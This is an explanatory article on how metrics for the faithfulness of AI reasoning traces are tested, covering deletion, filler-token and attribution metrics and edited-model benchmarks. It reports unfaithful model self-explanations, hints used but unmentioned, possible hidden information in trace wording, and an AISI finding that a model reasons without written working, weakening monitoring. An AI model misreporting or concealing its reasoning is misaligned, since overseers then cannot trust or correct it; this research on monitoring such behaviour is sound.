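# How faithfulness metrics for AI reasoning traces are validated

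## What a faithfulness metric claims to measure

Many large language models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, either because the prompt tells them to think step by step or because they were trained to. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing it often makes the answer more accurate. It also looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and people treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way of interpreting the model.

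A trace is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. A faithfulness metric scores the faithfulness of a trace, a single step or a whole model, as a number or a verdict. Researchers cannot read the computation directly, so each metric measures something more accessible, such as whether the answer changes when part of the trace is deleted, and relies on an argument that connects this to faithfulness. Researchers validate a metric by testing that argument on cases where they know, by construction or from other independent evidence, whether the trace is faithful.

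Developers commonly use one model to watch another, partly by reading its reasoning text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take about 6 minutes.

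### Faithfulness and its near relatives

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and most work on the subject uses it.

An explanation can look good and still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves problems like 36 + 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that handle addition. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after its answer, but a reasoning trace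 that showed the same working before the answer 95 would also be unfaithful, even though it would be correct and convincing.

The column addition is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a reader. Human judgement can determine whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) repeats an observation by Lyu and colleagues that when an explanation strikes people as odd, the oddness alone doesn't show whether the explanation misreports the model's reasoning or the model really does reason in an odd way.

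Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers wrongly in its trace, carries the wrong product forward and gives a wrong answer because of it. The trace contains an arithmetic error but accurately shows how the model reached its answer. Definitions vary, however. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be procedurally correct as well as true to the decision process, so this trace would be unfaithful by their definition. The standard metrics test only whether a trace is true to the decision process.

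A model is self-consistent when its outputs agree with one another, for instance when it gives the same answer after a researcher feeds its stated reasons back to it. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

There is also a stricter, causal definition. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, a training method meant to make traces more faithful, write z for the prompt, x for the trace and y for the answer, and call the process faithful if

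p(y | z, x) = p(y | x).

In other words, once the trace is written, the prompt has no further effect on the answer. This is easier to test than Jacovi and Goldberg's wording, but it is a somewhat different property. A model that accurately describes its working would fail if it still drew on the question's wording when producing the answer. A model could also pass with a trace that hides the useful information in its choice of words, where no reader would find it.

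Lanham and colleagues allow for a similar gap. They test for post-hoc rationalisation, which is reasoning written to justify an answer the model reached in another way. They grant that such reasoning could still be faithful, and that reasoning which does drive the answer could be unfaithful. They argue only that if the trace has no effect on the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to describe what does.

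### Why the computation gives no ready label

With an open model, a researcher can record every activation, meaning every number the network computes on its way to an answer. But the recording has no labels showing which activations make up the reasoning.

One difficulty is that a trace presents steps in sequence, while a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out several computations in parallel. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3, where the network may retrieve the result as a memorised fact, match it to the multiplication table for 8 and compute the quotient, all at the same time, even if the trace shows long division. They cite Dutta and colleagues, who found several parallel routes to an answer inside one model. Many features also share the same activations, so a single recorded activation value does not correspond to a single step of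 reasoning.

Suppose recall and calculation both produce 8, and the trace reports only the calculation. Whether the trace is faithful depends on how much of the computation it has to mention, and we cannot settle that by recording the computation. Barez and colleagues want a trace to disclose all the relevant causes, but not necessarily to match the internals one-to-one. Parcalabescu and Frank run into the same difficulty with parameters. Even a researcher who could inspect the model's internals would not know how much the parameters behind the answer can differ from those behind the explanation before the explanation is unfaithful.

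Experiments on a model's internals do not easily avoid this problem, because when researchers block one pathway, another can take over. This is known as the Hydra effect. If an answer stays the same after a component is removed, that therefore does not prove the component played no part in producing it.

Human readers can't judge faithfulness any better. Parcalabescu and Frank rule out human studies of faithfulness because nobody knows how seven billion parameters combine to make one prediction. Lanham and colleagues ran four different tests but said that, without ground truth, they could not tell how much weight to give each one.

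### The standard metrics

In one algebra question from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. Its trace restates the figures, multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 and gets 7.2%, which is choice D.

*Early answering* cuts such a trace short. The researchers gave the model none of the trace's sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time. They plotted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. The score is the area over that curve. It is 0 if the answer is the same at every length, and it is higher the later the model settles on its final answer. A model with 175 billion parameters scored 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra set that the Huhulians come from, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set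 of grade-school science questions.

The metric rests on the assumption that text written after the answer has settled did not produce it. This is reasonable, but it only concerns whether the model needed the text. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so a score near zero may show only that the questions were easy. Parcalabescu and Frank object that where the trace adds little, the test cannot distinguish a model that follows its trace from one that answers from the question alone. However, a model can need its trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the early-answering score of 0.26 was the second highest of the eight tasks.

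*Adding mistakes* keeps the trace at full length but inserts an error. A second model writes a wrong version of one sentence, and the model under test continues from there. In the Huhulian example, the 24% became 20%, the new continuation arrived at 6%, and since 6% was not among the choices, the model chose 4.67%. A changed answer suggests that the model was using the trace, and an unchanged one suggests that it was not. The test works only if the inserted sentence contains a mistake that matters. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of theirs were plausible mistakes. The model under test also writes the rest of the trace, so it can correct the error there and return to its first answer. The metric would then give a lower score to a trace that had recorded everything, including the correction.

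With *paraphrasing*, by contrast, the answer should stay the same. Lanham and colleagues were looking for information hidden in a trace's phrasing that helps the model but that a reader can't understand. They had another model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, let the original model finish the trace, and compared accuracy with and without the rewording. They left the closing sentences alone because those nearly always state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks. The test relies on rewording to keep the meaning and remove the hidden information. A model that ignores its trace entirely would also pass, because its answers wouldn't change either.

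In the *filler tokens* test, a row of ellipses replaces the whole trace. Lanham and colleagues used it to ask whether traces help merely by giving the network more tokens to compute over, which would mean that the text doesn't show the useful computation. The ellipses did not improve accuracy. Later papers have turned the test into a score for individual traces, which counts a trace as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer when dots replace it. Wang and colleagues still used filler tokens and early answering as their main metrics in July 2026. Scoring traces this way assumes that the dots don't help the model compute, but they do help some models. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models, after suitable training, used filler tokens to solve problems they had previously failed.

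All four tests began as yes-or-no questions about whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made them continuous. They take the model's score for its top answer before the corruption, ẑ, and after it, ẑ′, and define

faithfulness = ẑ − ẑ′,

except in paraphrasing, where they use 1 − (ẑ − ẑ′). If the score for choice D falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when dots replace the trace, the filler-token score is 0.6. The same fall under paraphrasing gives 0.4. They keep the sign of the difference on purpose, because a model that grows more confident after someone has wrecked its trace was presumably not relying on it.

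*Step removal* works at a finer grain. The experimenter deletes one step, or several, and measures how far the answer's probability moves. For a question q, an answer a and a trace x, the score of step i in its simplest form is

p(a | q, x) − p(a | q, x without step i).

Barez and colleagues recommend a coarser version of this metric, the loss of accuracy when steps are removed, as a standard evaluation. Both versions assume that removing a step that matters will affect the answer. If the step "0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072" is removed but the next sentence still says 7.2%, the result is still available, so the step scores near zero however much the model relied on it when it first wrote the trace. Redundant pathways inside the network have the same effect.

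*Simulatability* leaves the trace alone and asks what somebody else can do with it. A simulator, which in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments is a smaller language model, tries to predict the answer of the model under study, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the difference,

1ₛ(y | x, ε) − 1ₛ(y | x),

where x now stands for the input and ε for the explanation, and 1ₛ is 1 if the simulator predicts y correctly and 0 if it does not. On any single question the result can only be 1, 0 or −1. Researchers designed the measure for explanations that follow the answer. It assumes that whatever helps an outsider predict the answer also describes what caused it, and an explanation that ends with "so it must be D" helps a great deal whatever the cause was.

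*CC-SHAP*, which Parcalabescu and Frank devised, compares how the words of the input contribute to the answer with how they contribute to the explanation. It rests on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are the input tokens and the payout is the probability of an output token. The Shapley value φⱼ of token j is a weighted average of the change in that probability when j joins each possible subset of the other tokens. An input of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so the authors sample 41 of them; in general they sample 2p + 1 for p tokens. They then turn the values into shares,

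rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|,

and average the shares over all the tokens of the output. That gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). The metric is

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E)),

with cosine distance as the divergence DIV, so the result lies between −1 and 1. Take an input of three words that contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. An explanation with the same profile scores 1, and one with the profile reversed scores about 0.46.

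Parcalabescu and Frank treat similar contributions as necessary for faithfulness but do not claim they are sufficient. For example, 36 + 59 can be computed with a lookup table or by column addition, and both methods depend on the same two numbers. An explanation could therefore draw on those numbers in the right proportions and still describe the wrong procedure.

To measure *hint verbalisation*, the experimenter plants a hint in the prompt, for example a remark that the user thinks the answer is A, and collects the questions on which the model's answer changes to A. The score is the share of those traces that mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the rule in 2023 that a trace is unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace does not mention it. Unlike the other metrics, this one tests for a specific cause. It assumes that the hint caused the change, though random variation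 between runs could also have caused it, and that the model picked up on the hint in a form it could report. Parcalabescu and Frank doubt the second assumption because they think a model should not be expected to verbalise a feature it does not recognise. A person or program also has to judge whether a given phrase in the trace counts as a mention.

These metrics can disagree completely about a single model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of them on GPT-2, an early and weak language model, using 100 items from e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-2's traces scored 100% faithful on the hint test and paraphrasing, but 0% on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes. All five results occurred because GPT-2's answers stayed the same however the researchers changed the text. An unchanged answer counts as faithful in the first two tests and as unfaithful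 in the other three. The spread was less extreme for Llama 2 7B, a larger model, but its scores on the same items still ranged from 1% to 65%.

### Comparing a metric with reference labels

Such disagreement means that some of the metrics are wrong about GPT-2. To find out which, researchers need independent verdicts on which traces are faithful, called reference labels, and a way to measure how well a metric's scores match them. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In this made-up example, a faithful trace counts as positive.

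| Trace | Reference label | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | faithful | 0.9 |
| B | unfaithful | 0.6 |
| C | faithful | 0.4 |
| D | unfaithful | 0.3 |
| E | unfaithful | 0.1 |

Suppose traces A and C are faithful and B, D and E are unfaithful, which makes six pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace. A scores above B, D and E, while C scores above D and E but below B. The metric ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of about 0.17. The scores would still carry information about faithfulness, but unfaithful traces would tend to score higher.

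AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare CC-SHAP, which runs from −1 to 1, with an area-based metric that runs from 0 to 1. It therefore doesn't provide a threshold for separating faithful traces from unfaithful ones. A metric with an excellent AUROC may still give every trace a score between 0.50 and 0.51. Diagnosticity is similar, but it counts correct orderings within matched pairs of explanations for the same question.

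### What a good reference needs

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Researchers must know what caused the model's answer, usually because they introduced the cause themselves, and they must know it without relying on the metric being tested or a near copy of it. If the labels and the metric both come from deleting steps, a high AUROC shows only that two deletion tests agree. The labels must also match the metric's level of detail, so a verdict on a whole trace cannot validate a metric that scores single sentences.

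The reference has to contain faithful cases as well as unfaithful ones. Much of the literature collects examples of unfaithful traces, and a metric that labeled every trace unfaithful would look perfect on such a collection. AUROC would be undefined, because there would be no pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces to compare. The two groups should also be alike in other respects. If all the faithful traces in a test set were longer than the unfaithful ones, a word count would reach an AUROC of 1.0.

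Finally, the traces should resemble those that models normally write, because strange text can change a score by itself. The early-answering variant that Zaman and Srivastava first tested kept the first third of an explanation's characters, often cutting it off mid-sentence. When they shortened the explanations at grammatical points instead, the metric's ability to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones changed, and the gap between the two models they tested narrowed on three of four tasks. Barez and colleagues warn of the same confound in paraphrased steps, where a model may behave differently because the wording is unlike anything in its training, not because the step was important. The traces in Lanham and colleagues' experiments averaged four sentences, and a metric that works at that length may not work on the thousands of words that a current reasoning model can produce.

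All of these requirements are hard to meet at once. To be sure of the cause, researchers generally have to alter the model, the task or the text, and each alteration makes the test case less like the traces that people want to judge.

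## Edited models with matched explanations

To know why a model gave an answer, a researcher can plant the reason in advance. Zaman and Srivastava do this with false facts, in a test they call Causal Diagnosticity.

The researchers edit one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the Berlin copy and unfaithful for the London copy, and the reverse is true of the same explanation with "London" in place of "Berlin". Both explanations are factually false, support the same answer, and differ by one word, so a metric cannot distinguish them by length or style.

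To test a metric, the researchers run it on the Berlin copy with each sentence. If the metric measures faithfulness, the Berlin sentence should get the higher score. They repeat this over many questions. The metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks in the right order.

### From random scores to false facts

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity for an older type of explanation called feature attribution, which scores each word of the input by its importance to the prediction. Metrics for these explanations contradicted one another. For one short film review, Chan and colleagues compared attributions from four methods, including the widely used LIME. One metric ranked LIME's attributions as the most faithful, and another ranked them last.

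Write u ≻ v if explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, and u ≻ꜰ v if metric F scores it as more faithful. The diagnosticity of F is

D(F) = P(u ≻ꜰ v | u ≻ v).

To estimate this, researchers need pairs in which u is more faithful, and they can't find them with a metric whose validity is in doubt. Chan and colleagues settled for pairs in which u was very likely to be more faithful. They took u from a real attribution method and made v by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each word. These numbers can't reflect the model's reasoning because they don't depend on the model. They proved that if u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true one. They did not measure ε but argued that it should be small.

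The best metric in the comparison was comprehensiveness, which deletes the words marked as important and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls. It ordered about 77% of pairs correctly for BERT (a small transformer) and 76% for a simpler network. One of the attribution methods on the u side also deletes words and measures the fall in probability, so part of the reference used the same basic operation as comprehensiveness.

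Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured an average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for comprehensiveness, meaning that it scored the explanations above random numbers less than half the time. They used a normalised version of the metric and a partly different set of tasks and attribution methods. Sufficiency, which keeps the important words and deletes the rest, averaged 0.349. They suspected that deleting words was the problem, because a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may process it differently from the original. Their alternative blanks out a random part of each word's internal vector, in proportion to the word's importance. This raised the averages to 0.529 and 0.462, which are still close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A diagnosticity score evidently depends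 on the data, the model and the explanations as well as on the metric.

Random numbers have no good equivalent in language. A string of random words isn't an explanation, and a metric that gave it a low score would have shown very little. Zaman and Srivastava therefore take the unfaithful explanation from the other edited copy. If Z is the set of pairs, ε̄ the explanation that matches the tested copy and ε̃ the one that matches the other copy, then

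D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ d(ε̄ᵢ, ε̃ᵢ),

where d is 1 if F scores ε̄ higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if F scores ε̃ higher.

Suppose the metric is Filler Tokens, which replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls. In this invented case, the Berlin copy gives "no" a score of 0.95 after the Berlin sentence, 0.85 after the London sentence and 0.60 after dots. The metric therefore gives the Berlin sentence 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and the London sentence 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The Berlin sentence gets the higher value, so the pair counts as 1.

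### The tasks and the edits

Fact-checking, the simplest of the four tasks, uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris. For "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy is edited to encode that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.

In the analogy task, the model has to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with Tonga or France. One copy of the model keeps the real capitals. The other is edited so that Lyon is the capital of France, but Paris is still a French city. Both copies should choose France, the first because Paris is the capital and the second because Paris is a city there. The explanation that Paris is a city in France is true for both copies, so only the edited copy can serve as the test model.

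The object-counting task asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two. Suppose an edit makes one copy treat countertops as fruits and grapes as furniture. That copy should still count two fruits, but they are now the countertop and the kiwifruit.

Questions in the multi-hop task require several facts. For example, to decide whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven, one copy of the model uses three as Baldwin's number of children and the other uses four. Zaman and Srivastava took the questions from an existing set, StrategyQA, and had GPT-4o write the false variants and the explanations, which they checked by hand. They kept 200 examples. This task is the hardest for a metric because the two explanations in a pair can be almost identical.

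The main editing method, in-context editing (ICE), puts the false fact in the prompt with an instruction to use it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The fact stays in the prompt while the metric alters the explanation. The two copies are therefore the same network with a different line in the prompt. The other method, MEMIT, changes weights in the layers that store factual associations. It requires each fact to fit a template of subject, relation and object, so it can't be used for the multi-hop task.

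### Results on two small models

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The table gives each metric's diagnosticity when the models were edited with ICE and the explanations were written to match the edits, first for Qwen and then for Gemma. Early Answering truncates the explanation, while Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing rewrite it. CC-SHAP compares how the input words contribute to the explanation and to the answer, and Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.

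| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
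| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

Filler Tokens was the only metric to score statistically significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. It also won the most head-to-head comparisons, with a score of 29 against 18 for the runner-up, Early Answering. On the multi-hop task, no other metric was significantly above chance for both models, and Filler Tokens reached only 0.585 on Gemma, about two and a half standard errors above chance with 200 questions.

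Results often differ between the two models. On the analogy task, CC-SHAP appears to work very well with Gemma but is misleading with Qwen, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Ties and signs

The results were quite different in an earlier version of the paper, where no metric beat chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing, the most reliable metric, beat chance in five of eight cases. Filler Tokens scored 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the published version. Between the two versions, Zaman and Srivastava changed how they treated ties and the scoring formula.

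The earlier version counted a tie as a failure, as Chan and colleagues had done. For example, a metric might score the faithful explanation higher in one of ten pairs, score the unfaithful one higher in another, and give equal scores in the remaining eight. If ties count for nothing, its diagnosticity is 1/10 = 0.10, which makes it look as if it usually scores the unfaithful explanation higher. If each tie counts one half, its diagnosticity is (1 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.50. The second figure is fairer, because the metric was right as often as it was wrong. But choosing at random would also average 0.50, so the figure doesn't show how rarely this metric scored the two explanations differently.

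Ties are common when a metric can return only two or three values. One metric in Chan and colleagues' comparison checks only whether the predicted class changes when the most important word is deleted. Deleting one word seldom changes the class, so most explanations get the same score, and the metric's diagnosticity for BERT was 8%. Simulatability had the same problem. On fact-checking with Qwen, it scored 0.013 in the earlier version and 0.501 in the published one. If both figures come from the same measurements, about 98% of the pairs were ties.

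The two versions also give figures for the original binary form of Filler Tokens, which records only whether the answer changed. For Qwen on fact-checking, the figure went from 0.008 to 0.500, which again implies about 98% ties. On object counting it went from 0.047 to 0.444, which by the same arithmetic implies roughly 79% ties. The metric was right on about 5% of the object-counting pairs and wrong on 16%, so when it did separate two explanations, it was wrong about three times as often as it was right.

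Ties are rare with continuous scores. On Qwen, the continuous forms of Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes beat the binary forms on all four tasks, with Filler Tokens rising from 0.500 to 0.828 on fact-checking. The continuous form of Paraphrasing scored lower than the binary form on three of the four tasks, though Zaman and Srivastava describe the losses as generally small and not statistically significant.

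The tie rule can't explain what happened to the continuous scores on Gemma:

| Metric, on Gemma | Fact-checking, earlier | Fact-checking, published | Object counting, earlier | Object counting, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.280 | 0.893 | 0.266 | 0.843 |
| Early Answering | 0.416 | 0.838 | 0.286 | 0.724 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.405 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.579 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.563 | 0.525 | 0.581 | 0.385 |
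| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.506 |

CC-SHAP's results did not change between the two versions. It rarely produces ties, and it does not measure a change in the answer's score. The metrics whose results changed all corrupt the explanation, and their formula had changed. The earlier version used the absolute change in the answer's score, |ẑ − ẑ′|, where ẑ and ẑ′ are the scores before and after corruption, while the published version keeps the sign.

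In one of the paper's examples, a model has to count the animals among a dog, a saxophone and a horse. Its score for the correct answer was 0.85 with a faithful explanation and rose to 0.95 when dots replaced the explanation, so the model became more confident without it. Suppose an unfaithful explanation of the same answer gave 0.75, which also rose to 0.95 with dots. The absolute changes are 0.10 and 0.20, so the unfaithful explanation gets the higher faithfulness score. With signs, the changes are −0.10 and −0.20, so the faithful explanation gets the higher score. If dots often raised Gemma's confidence, this reversal would explain how Filler Tokens could go from well below chance to well above it.

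It may also explain why Paraphrasing did well at first. In absolute form, its score is 1 − |ẑ − ẑ′|, which is higher for small changes, while the Filler Tokens score is higher for large ones. On object counting with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the earlier version reported 0.936 for Paraphrasing and 0.084 for Filler Tokens, which sum to nearly 1. If unfaithful explanations produced larger changes than faithful ones under almost any corruption, one metric would score very well and the other very badly, even if neither detected much about the reasoning.

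Keeping the sign makes sense, but the ranking of the metrics depends heavily on this choice, and Zaman and Srivastava made it after publishing unsigned results on the same tasks. The signed scores need to be tested on other data. On the multi-hop task, even CC-SHAP's scores differ between the two versions, so something else about that task must have changed too.

### What the dots contribute

In the main results, Filler Tokens replaces every character of the explanation with three dots. "Researcher" is four letters longer than "lawyer", so the explanation that calls Rihanna a researcher ends up with twelve more dots than the one that calls her a lawyer. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single group of three dots. The metric's score rose to 0.948 for Qwen and 0.928 for Gemma on fact-checking, and to 0.742 and 0.765 on multi-hop, but barely changed on object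 counting. They concluded that a more natural corruption makes the metric more robust.

The formula suggests another reason. With a single group of dots, the prompt after corruption is identical for both explanations in a pair. As long as both explanations lead to the same answer, ẑ′ is identical too, and it cancels:

[ẑ(ε̄) − ẑ′] − [ẑ(ε̃) − ẑ′] = ẑ(ε̄) − ẑ(ε̃).

In the Berlin example, 0.35 is higher than 0.25 only because 0.95 is higher than 0.85. The same 0.60 is subtracted from both confidences, so its value doesn't affect the ranking. A metric that left out the dots and recorded only the model's confidence after each explanation would rank the pairs the same way.

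The paper's own figures suggest that the naturalness of the replacement matters little. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows (¶) in place of the dots. With Qwen, all five symbols gave the same scores, 0.948 on fact-checking and 0.786 on analogy, even though pilcrows are a less natural replacement than dots.

The high score therefore shows that the Berlin copy is usually more confident in its answer after a sentence that agrees with the edit than after one that contradicts it. This is some evidence about faithfulness, because the pairs are designed so that the faithful explanation is the one that agrees with the edit. But matched pairs don't test how people normally use Filler Tokens, which is to compare traces from different questions, where ẑ′ varies and does affect the order.

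In the binary form, the cancellation produces a tie whenever both explanations lead to the same answer and are replaced by the same three dots, because either both answers change or neither does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) nevertheless combines the single group of dots with the binary rule, and cites Zaman and Srivastava's finding that non-repeating filler is more reliable. That finding concerned continuous scores, so it doesn't support a yes-or-no verdict on a single trace.

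Wang and colleagues use the binary metric differently. They replace the traces for 500 questions with filler and report the share of answers that change. This rate can reveal a difference between two models even if the metric provides little information about any one trace. Causal Diagnosticity does not test such rates, so its poor results for binary scores are not evidence against them.

### Sensitivity to unnatural text

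All of the corruption metrics feed the model text it would be unlikely to write, and the unfamiliarity alone can lower its confidence. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against drawing conclusions about faithfulness from such out-of-distribution text, and proposes a metric based on the model's internal states, partly to avoid using such text.

Early Answering's results depend too much on where the reasoning is cut. When Zaman and Srivastava moved the cut from a fixed point to a grammatical one, such as just before "while" or "since", the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three tasks but widened on analogies.

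Gemma's scores also moved much less than Qwen's under Early Answering and Filler Tokens. Diagnosticity depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.5. When the difference is tiny, a stray change in wording can determine which score is higher, and Zaman and Srivastava suspect that some of the metrics are overly sensitive to such noise.

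A further problem with filler is that it can help current models compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes Greenblatt's experiments on recent Google and Anthropic models that had no special training with filler. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34% when it had 300 counting tokens before its answer. In the paper's own experiments, longer filler helped more, up to a point. Replacing the written reasoning with a long row of dots may therefore give the model room to redo some of it. The metric would then show only a small fall in confidence, and the trace would look unfaithful even if the model had relied on it. A single group of dots leaves little room for this, which is a better reason to prefer it than its diagnosticity.

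### Whether the edit took hold

The reference labels are correct only if the false fact caused the answer. If the edit does not affect the Berlin copy's answer, the Berlin sentence is not a faithful explanation of that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. If an edit worked, the matching explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all fact-checking pairs, a smaller share of multi-hop pairs, and a still smaller share of object-counting pairs. On the analogy task it did in fewer than half the pairs, probably because the edits contradict very well-known facts about capital cities. They say the ICE results for this task should be considered unreliable.

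Failed edits can make a good metric look bad. Suppose that a metric orders 90% of correctly labelled pairs correctly. Suppose also that the edit fails in 60% of the pairs, and that the copy then reasons from the real capital, so the labels on those pairs are the wrong way round. The measured diagnosticity would be

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Chan and colleagues' proof does not help here, because it guarantees a small error only if ε is small.

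The analogy task has another weakness. In the altered copy, the faithful explanation always says that Paris is a city in France, and the unfaithful one always says that Paris is the capital. A metric that responded only to this difference in wording could score close to 1 on one model and close to 0 on another. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen seem to fit this pattern. The wording could also distort the perplexity check, since a sentence about capitals may simply be more probable. Without the analogy results, Filler Tokens still leads, but on three tasks instead of four.

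Even a good perplexity result is only indirect evidence. With ICE, the prompt contains a line such as "Rihanna is a lawyer", and language models readily repeat what is in their prompts. A low perplexity for an explanation that repeats the line shows that the line affected the model's text predictions, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

Fact-checking is the easiest of the four tasks and also the most trustworthy, because its answers give better evidence that the edit worked. An unedited model should say that Rihanna is a singer, so if a copy answers no, the edit is the likely cause. In the other three tasks, the edit is designed to leave the correct answer unchanged. A copy that ignored its edit would still count two fruits and choose France, so its answers don't show whether the edit worked.

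Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Believe It or Not*. They tested whether models treat implanted facts like genuine knowledge by checking whether a fact carries over to related questions several steps away, survives direct challenge and resembles real knowledge in the model's internal states. Simple prompting and mechanistic editing, the families that ICE and MEMIT belong to, failed to implant facts deeply. Training on many generated documents consistent with the fact often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle. A shallow edit may be enough for a question that asks about the edited fact directly, but it is a more serious problem for the multi-hop task, because the model has to use the fact in later steps.

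Switching from ICE to MEMIT made the edits on Qwen much more reliable for analogies and object counting, but on fact-checking their success fell by nearly 50%. The diagnosticity scores from the two methods differed significantly only on fact-checking, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the choice of method makes little difference overall. An earlier version of their paper had supported this with correlations of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores. But that version counted ties as failures, so metrics that nearly always tied scored near zero under both methods, and a few such points can produce a high correlation by themselves. On fact-checking, the score for Filler Tokens had fallen from 0.824 with ICE to 0.459 with MEMIT.

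Another problem would remain even if every edit worked. The researchers place the London sentence before the Berlin copy's answer, so the copy can use the sentence and may answer no because of it. Under the causal definition that Wang and colleagues use, in which only the trace should affect the answer, the explanation would then count as faithful even though it is labelled unfaithful. The labels describe how the edited copy would have reasoned on its own, while the metrics measure how it responds to text it was given.

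### Explanations that models write themselves

Zaman and Srivastava used mostly synthetic explanations, each written to mention the edited fact. When Qwen generated its own explanations of up to 100 tokens, the metrics generally scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. They consider the synthetic explanations a strong and efficient alternative.

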